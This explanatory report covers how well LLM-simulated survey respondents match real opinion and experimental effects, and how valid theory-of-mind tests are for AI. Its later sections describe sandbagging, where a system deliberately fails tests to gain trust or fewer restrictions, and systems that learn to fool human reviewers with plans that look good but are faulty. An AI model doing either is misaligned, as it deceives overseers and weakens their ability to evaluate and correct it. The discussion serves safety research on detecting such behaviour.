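Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found that 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with people. This is an extreme form of the under-dispersion that Peng and colleagues found in the Columbia twins. The twins put support for legal abortion in all or most cases at 62%, close to the real 60%, but that total hid two errors. They underestimated the share who wanted it legal in all cases by ten points and overestimated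 the share who wanted it legal in most cases by 12. None of the twins wanted it illegal in all cases, a view held by 11% of people.

The twins' answers also overstated how much people know. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that the twins answered about 80% of the factual questions correctly, while people got about half right. On one question, 98% of twins correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of people. On opinion questions, the twins chose "not sure" 4% of the time and people 16%, even though the model was instructed that it was realistic not to know some things.

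Even with an exact estimate of how opinion is divided, a model that predicts each individual as accurately as possible can exaggerate agreement. Suppose 70 of 100 Republicans support a policy, and nothing else about them helps to predict who does. Predicting "support" for everyone is right for 70 people, the best possible result, but the simulated poll shows 100% support. If the model instead predicts "support" for each person with 70% probability, the poll is about right, but only about 58 of the individual predictions are correct (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

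Personal data can also make a group of simulated respondents look much more like the public while adding little to the model's knowledge of who would give which answer. In Jia and colleagues' Dutch study, it raised GPT-5.4's share of exact matches by only about five percentage points. But the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers, where 0 means they are identical, fell from 0.53 to 0.31. About 70% of the improvement came from background facts such as age and income.

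### A test on the 2026 Senate elections

Five weeks before the November 2026 elections, Verasight tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, by using it to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. The voters were invented people with realistic combinations of characteristics, not twins of real people.

| Forecast | Typical error in the margin | Average lean towards Republicans | Winners predicted |
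|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters | 8.3 points | 5.7 points | 9 of 14 |
| Polling averages from the same day | 6.4 points | 3.8 points | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the square of the error left after subtracting the lean. Without the lean, the error would be √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the simulation and 5.1 points for the polls, so much of the simulation's disadvantage came from an error shared across the states.

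The difference is small for a test with only 14 races, and Verasight has a commercial interest in showing that real surveys are better. Still, the company published a result in which real polls also had large errors.

Unlike Pew's twins, these simulated voters understated the differences between groups. This may be because Verasight recorded the probability that each simulated voter would choose a candidate. In the example of the 100 Republicans, averaging probabilities of 70% gives the right total, while counting each one's likelier answer gives 100%. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different models, people and questions.

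### Predicting the effects of experiments

Simulated groups have done better at predicting how people respond to an intervention, such as an argument for a policy. The treatment effect is the difference the intervention makes:

treatment effect = average answer with the argument − average answer without it

Some shared errors cancel in this subtraction. Suppose the argument raises real support from 40% to 45% and simulated support from 52% to 57%. Both simulated totals are 12 points too high, but the five-point effect is correct.

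In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, which had 469 effects and 119,330 real participants. The predicted effects were strongly correlated with the real ones and about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), covered 476 effects, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain the result.

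GPT-4 was better at ranking the effects than at estimating their size. In a commentary, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every effect leaves the correlation unchanged, so researchers could still use such predictions to choose which message to test. But the predictions would be as misleading for choosing a sample size as the exaggerated effects from Park and colleagues' twins.

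The correlations were lower in 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Other studies suggest that models have more trouble when an effect depends on the circumstances. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reached 78% accuracy on 276 experiments in everyday settings, but found that ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas made outcomes harder to predict.

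Predicting individual answers well doesn't guarantee predicting the effects of interventions well. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 interventions about climate change. They compared three small, older LLMs, including GPT-4o-mini, with two conventional statistical models. The table shows average errors on a scale from 0 to 100.

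| Method | Error in a person's answer | Error in the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Statistical models | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The statistical models had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers. But errors for individuals and errors in the effects were also nearly unrelated among the language models' predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.10 across countries. When the researchers gave the language models examples of answers from similar people, the errors for individuals fell, but the errors in the effects grew in eight of nine comparisons.

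Part of the problem was that the simulated answers linked belief to action too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 in people and 0.39 in the simulated answers. When Li and Ji told the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes, its estimate of the effect on action improved for one intervention, barely changed for another and got much worse for a third.

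## What a score can and cannot establish

A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after. A spelling test has little construct validity if pupils can copy the words from a poster on the wall. Psychologists were arguing about the construct validity of theory-of-mind tests long before anyone gave the tests to a language model.

### How well the tests work on people

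People who take a good test twice should get similar scores. Those scores should also agree with their scores on other tests of the same ability, and help predict what the ability is supposed to affect, such as how well they get on with others.

*Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024) reviewed 273 studies that gave 75 tests to about 47,640 adults. It found no information about reliability for 30 of the tests. Only six tests had any evidence on whether people get similar scores when they retake them.

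Many of the tests were also too easy for adults. On about half of those with figures available, adults averaged more than 85% of the possible points on at least one part. These included the strange stories and the faux pas test that Strachan and colleagues later gave to GPT-4. Such a test can show whether a model does about as well as a typical adult, but it leaves little room to show that the model does better.

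The tests agree poorly with one another. Yeung and colleagues found 93 reported correlations between pairs of tests, and 63 were above 0.19, a typical correlation in research on differences between people. But at a correlation of 0.19, one test accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. The reviewers also counted only the highest correlation when a study reported several for the same pair.

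Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, looked at two popular tests, the strange stories and Reading the Mind in the Eyes. In the second, people choose the word that best describes the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. Across 27 groups of participants, scores on the two tests had an average correlation of 0.089. Low reliability weakens a correlation, but if both tests had a reliability of 0.6, correcting for it would raise the average only to about 0.15.

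In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, Kate Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay found the same lack of agreement in preschoolers, older children and adults. Scores varied widely on every task, so the lack of agreement can't be due to the tasks being too easy.

Either some of the tests are bad or theory of mind is several abilities with one name. Researchers still disagree about whether it is a single ability (Dowker and Frye, 2025, *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*). If it is several, a model's average score across many kinds of test has no clear meaning, and a bad score on one kind doesn't prove that a good score on another is fake.

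Several of the tests also measure language ability. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite a study in which vocabulary predicted nearly three quarters of the variation in false-belief scores. Language models therefore probably have an advantage on these tests that is unrelated to understanding people.

It is also unclear whether the scores predict much about social life. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list dozens of studies in which scores did not predict everyday social skills, empathy, persuasion or deception. They were looking for such failures, so their list doesn't show how common they are. But Yeung and colleagues found only nine relevant results for the eight most widely used tests, four showing a link with social functioning and five showing none.

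### Two problems with the false-belief task

In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, Bloom and German (2000) argue that passing the task takes more than theory of mind, and that a child can have theory of mind without passing it.

Their evidence for the first claim includes tasks that three-year-olds fail even though nobody in them has a false belief. In one, someone photographs a scene and then changes it, and the child must say what the photograph shows. In another, which involves no picture, the experimenter puts a marble in a box, next to a basket, and hides both containers behind a screen. The child then watches a second marble go into another box in front of the screen and move from there to another basket. Three-year-olds get it wrong when asked where the marble behind the screen is. They seem to have trouble ignoring what they can see, which would also make them fail the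 Sally-Anne task.

For the second claim, they cite a study in which two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf and later had to ask a parent for help. The children named the toy and pointed to the shelf more often if the parent had not seen where it went. The children evidently had some idea of what the parent knew, though children that young fail the false-belief task.

Bloom and German still see a use for the task. They think a success is informative, even though a failure may mean little, and that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. A language model's success is less surprising because, unlike a chimpanzee, it has been trained on text about Sally and Anne.

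### Matching the answer or the computation

Hu and colleagues describe theory of mind as a process that takes an observed action and produces a mental state. If someone walks to the fridge, for example, we infer that they are hungry. They distinguish three claims that researchers may be making when they say that a model has theory of mind:

- The model infers the same mental states as people do.
- It also uses the same computation to infer them.
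- That computation is a theory of how mental states cause actions, which the model runs backwards from the action to its cause.

Each claim includes the one before it. Most of the evidence for machine theory of mind supports only the first claim, and most of the evidence against it concerns the later ones, so both sides can be right.

Hu and colleagues want researchers to study the computation behind theory of mind, because nobody could test every behaviour it makes possible. They recommend tests that keep the principle the same and change the situation. In the AGENT benchmark, a model may learn from scenes in which a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test then uses scenes in which the figure goes through a hole in a barrier instead of around it.

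There is also a good case for judging models only by what they do. People judge one another this way, since nobody can observe another person's mental states. Psychologists don't agree on what computation people use, so it is hard to say what a model would have to match. And anyone worried that a system will deceive them cares whether it can, whatever process it uses. Hu and colleagues accept that when a product could harm its users, developers may want it to succeed in every setting, however complicated.

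Training a program only to predict the next word rewards correct predictions but doesn't specify how the model makes them. A model could therefore acquire something like theory of mind as a by-product, as Kosinski suggests. Some critics argue that such a program must be repeating memorised patterns, but Keller and Eisenmann reply that this misunderstands what the training can produce.

Researchers can test a system in only a small sample of situations, and knowing how it reached its answers helps them predict what it will do in the rest. This is the main reason the computation matters to someone who wants to know whether a system has a usable model of humans. Two systems that behaved identically in every situation would be equally useful and equally dangerous, even if they computed their answers differently.

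### Whether tests made for humans carry over

Trott and colleagues raise the possibility that the false-belief task has different construct validity for people and for language models. Similarly, multiplying two four-digit numbers mentally is a fair test of a person's memory and concentration, but giving the same problem to a pocket calculator tests neither.

Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* that researchers should stop trying to raise models' scores on these tests and instead study how people and AI systems adapt to each other. They cite an experiment in which an AI system's own theory of mind made no significant difference to how well it worked in a team with a person, but helping the person understand the system did matter.

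Part of their argument is that models don't have human experiences or motives. That may be true, but a system can predict something without experiencing it, as weather models do. Their criticism of the format is more convincing. Most of the tests use questions about characters in a fixed story, and the studies that made models act on their knowledge found that models often answered correctly but didn't act correctly.

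A test that is poorly suited to a machine can also miss an ability the machine has. Keller and Eisenmann report an argument that language models perceive and process the world differently from people, so any theory of mind they have would probably look different too. A test designed around what four-year-olds find hard could fail to detect it.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

Suppose a system either has a usable model of humans or relies on a shortcut, and a researcher considers the two equally likely before testing it. A system with a usable model passes a standard false-belief test 95% of the time, and one with a shortcut passes 60% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the system passes, the probability that it has a usable model is:

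0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) = 0.61

The pass raised the probability only from 50% to 61%, because most systems with a shortcut pass too. If the researcher instead uses an altered story, like the ones with a transparent bag, and systems with a shortcut pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. The table also shows the probability after a failure, and the effect of a confusing prompt that makes a system with a usable model fail most of the time.

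| Test | Usable model passes | Shortcut passes | Probability of a usable model after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard story | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Altered story | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Altered story with a confusing prompt | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

On the standard story, a researcher learns much more from a failure than from a pass, because a capable system should rarely fail something so easy. With the confusing prompt, a pass is still fairly good evidence that the system is capable, but the researcher can conclude almost nothing from a failure.

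Giving the system more stories of the same kind may not help much, because a shortcut that works on one will probably work on the others. The rule "people look where they left things," for example, works on every story with the usual plot. If the results were instead independent, a system with a shortcut would pass ten standard stories in a row only 0.6% of the time, and ten passes would raise the probability of a usable model to 99%.

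Contamination similarly weakens the evidence from a pass. If the altered story gets into the training data and a system without a usable model would pass it 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system has a usable model to only 54%. The result also depends on the starting probability. A researcher who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the system had a usable model would raise that to only 51% after a pass on the uncontaminated altered story.

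Nobody knows the true pass rates, though researchers can estimate how well a particular shortcut does by testing a program that follows it. Real systems also don't divide neatly into two kinds. GPT-4o, for instance, may have had several narrow theories of mind that worked in different settings.

### How a capable system can fail

A model can fail because of how the researcher asks the question. On SimpleToM, GPT-4o usually misjudged people's behaviour until prompts told it to consider what each person knew. On the faux pas test, GPT-4 was apparently too cautious to state its inferences.

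As models improve, researchers test them with harder stories, which are usually longer and have more characters and more facts about the physical world. A model may then fail because it lost track of the plot. Hu and colleagues describe such models as wrong for the wrong reasons.

A system could also fail on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. It might do this if it had learned that a low score would lead its developers to trust it more or restrict it less. To fail convincingly, it would need to know the right answers and which mistakes a weaker system would make, so the deception would require some knowledge of the people running the test.

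In the example above, suppose a system with a usable model deliberately fails half of the altered stories it could have passed. The probability that a system that fails has a usable model is then 37% instead of 5%.

Sandbagging can show up as a score far below chance on two-way questions. Random guessing would get half of them right, so a system that scores far lower must have some information about the right answers. But such a score doesn't prove that the system failed on purpose. Llama 3.1 405B scored far below chance on SimpleToM's judgement questions, probably because it didn't account for what the characters knew.

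Researchers can also train a model briefly on similar questions to see whether its score jumps. But as in Saxena and colleagues' experiments, a jump doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

### Proposals for AI without models of humans

False failures matter most if the aim is to build a system that knows little about people. In the 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that more researchers should look for ways to build advanced AI that doesn't model human preferences, thinking or behaviour. They present this as an addition to other AI safety work and say their arguments aren't decisive.

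Their main reason is that such a system would be easier to check. They imagine an AI that designs a city's public transport network. Human reviewers can judge only whether its plans look good to them. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may produce plans that look good but would work badly.

Suppose the system produces 100 plans, of which 20 are good and 80 have serious faults. Reviewers accept all the good plans and miss the faults in 10% of the bad ones, so they accept 28 plans, of which 71% are good. Now suppose the system can predict what reviewers tend to overlook, and they miss the faults in half of the bad plans. They then accept 60 plans, of which only 33% are good. Their approval is now much weaker evidence that a plan is good, even though they are as careful as before.

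Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors, because an accurate model of people would help a faulty system manipulate them or hide what it was doing. They think a system that models people in detail might contain something that can suffer, or parts that pursue their own goals, though they consider the added risk from such parts small.

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a plan called STEM AI, in which developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also examine its internal activity to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. One argument for this plan is that detecting whether a system is thinking about people at all may be easier than telling whether its thoughts about them are honest.

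Keeping information about people out of the system would be difficult. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. Mathematics includes puzzles about who knows what, and cryptography textbooks often feature characters called Alice and Bob who keep secrets from each other. If people grade the steps of the system's reasoning as well as its results, the system learns more about them from their feedback.

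Leaving people out could also make the system less useful. Developers would have to describe exactly what they wanted because they couldn't rely on the system to understand what they meant. Imitating how people think may also be the easiest way to do some tasks well.

### What would show that the knowledge is absent

A single low score on a false-belief test would not be enough to show that a system lacks an understanding of beliefs. A system trained only on mathematics might fail because its training data never mentioned marbles or baskets. The other tasks that Bloom and German describe would be useful controls, since they resemble the false-belief task but don't involve anyone's beliefs. If the system answered correctly about what was in an old photograph and where the marble was behind the screen, but not about what Sally thought, it would be more likely to have a specific gap in its understanding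 of beliefs. Tests with moving shapes, like those in AGENT, would avoid much of the problem with language.

The tests would have to cover the right kind of knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant's main worry is that a system will learn what people approve of, which it could do even if it couldn't follow a false-belief story like the one about Sally. Researchers could test for this by showing the system pairs of plans in which the worse one looks better and asking it to predict which reviewers would choose. They could also use survey questions to test whether it predicts people's opinions any better than a guess that ignores who they are.

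Researchers would also have to try hard to make the system succeed, using many prompts, worked examples and some further training. They could give the same training to another system that had definitely never seen any material about people. If the tested system learned much faster than the other, it probably had some of the knowledge already.

Looking inside the network would help, but a simple probe can miss a belief that the network stores in a form the probe can't read. We could also find a relevant mechanism and wrongly conclude that the network has learned about minds. Steele and colleagues found that the mechanism that kept Anna's belief separate from reality also worked for paintings and hypothetical situations. A system that reasons about hypothetical cases in physics might therefore have this mechanism, which is part of what it needs to reason about beliefs, without ever having learned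 about minds.

The two main ways to keep knowledge out of a model are filtering its training data and unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses something it has learned. To measure whether filtering had removed knowledge of people, researchers would need to train two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, and give both the same tests. To measure unlearning, they would need to test the model before and after the change and check how easily it could relearn what it had lost.

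The language models in the studies described so far had all learned from large amounts of human writing, so their scores don't show what a model would still know about people if its training data were filtered. Wu and colleagues came closest to an unlearning experiment, but the parameters they changed also affected how well the models tracked word order. A lower score after unlearning could likewise mean that the developers had damaged another ability.

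Even convincing evidence that a system has no models of humans would apply only to the system at the time of the test. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop such models than one trained on human text and video. But the first system could start learning about people if it were later connected to the internet.

### Whether a low score rules out influence

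A system can influence people without doing well on these tests. OpenAI's o3 persuaded many human targets even though it did no better than chance at the task designed to require planning theory of mind. People's scores on theory-of-mind tests don't reliably predict how well they persuade or deceive others, so there is little reason to expect a model's scores to do so.

A system could also mislead people without knowing anything about them. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that when reviewers reject a system's plan, the developers will probably change the system and try again, which filters out the faults reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. After enough rounds, this selection can produce a system that fools its reviewers without representing them internally. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the effect to be weaker than in a system that models people, because reviewers check its work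 much less often than training adjusts it. But a theory-of-mind test wouldn't detect the problem. To find it, developers would need a check that doesn't depend on the same reviewers' judgement, such as running a planned transport network in a traffic simulation or trying it out on a few streets first.
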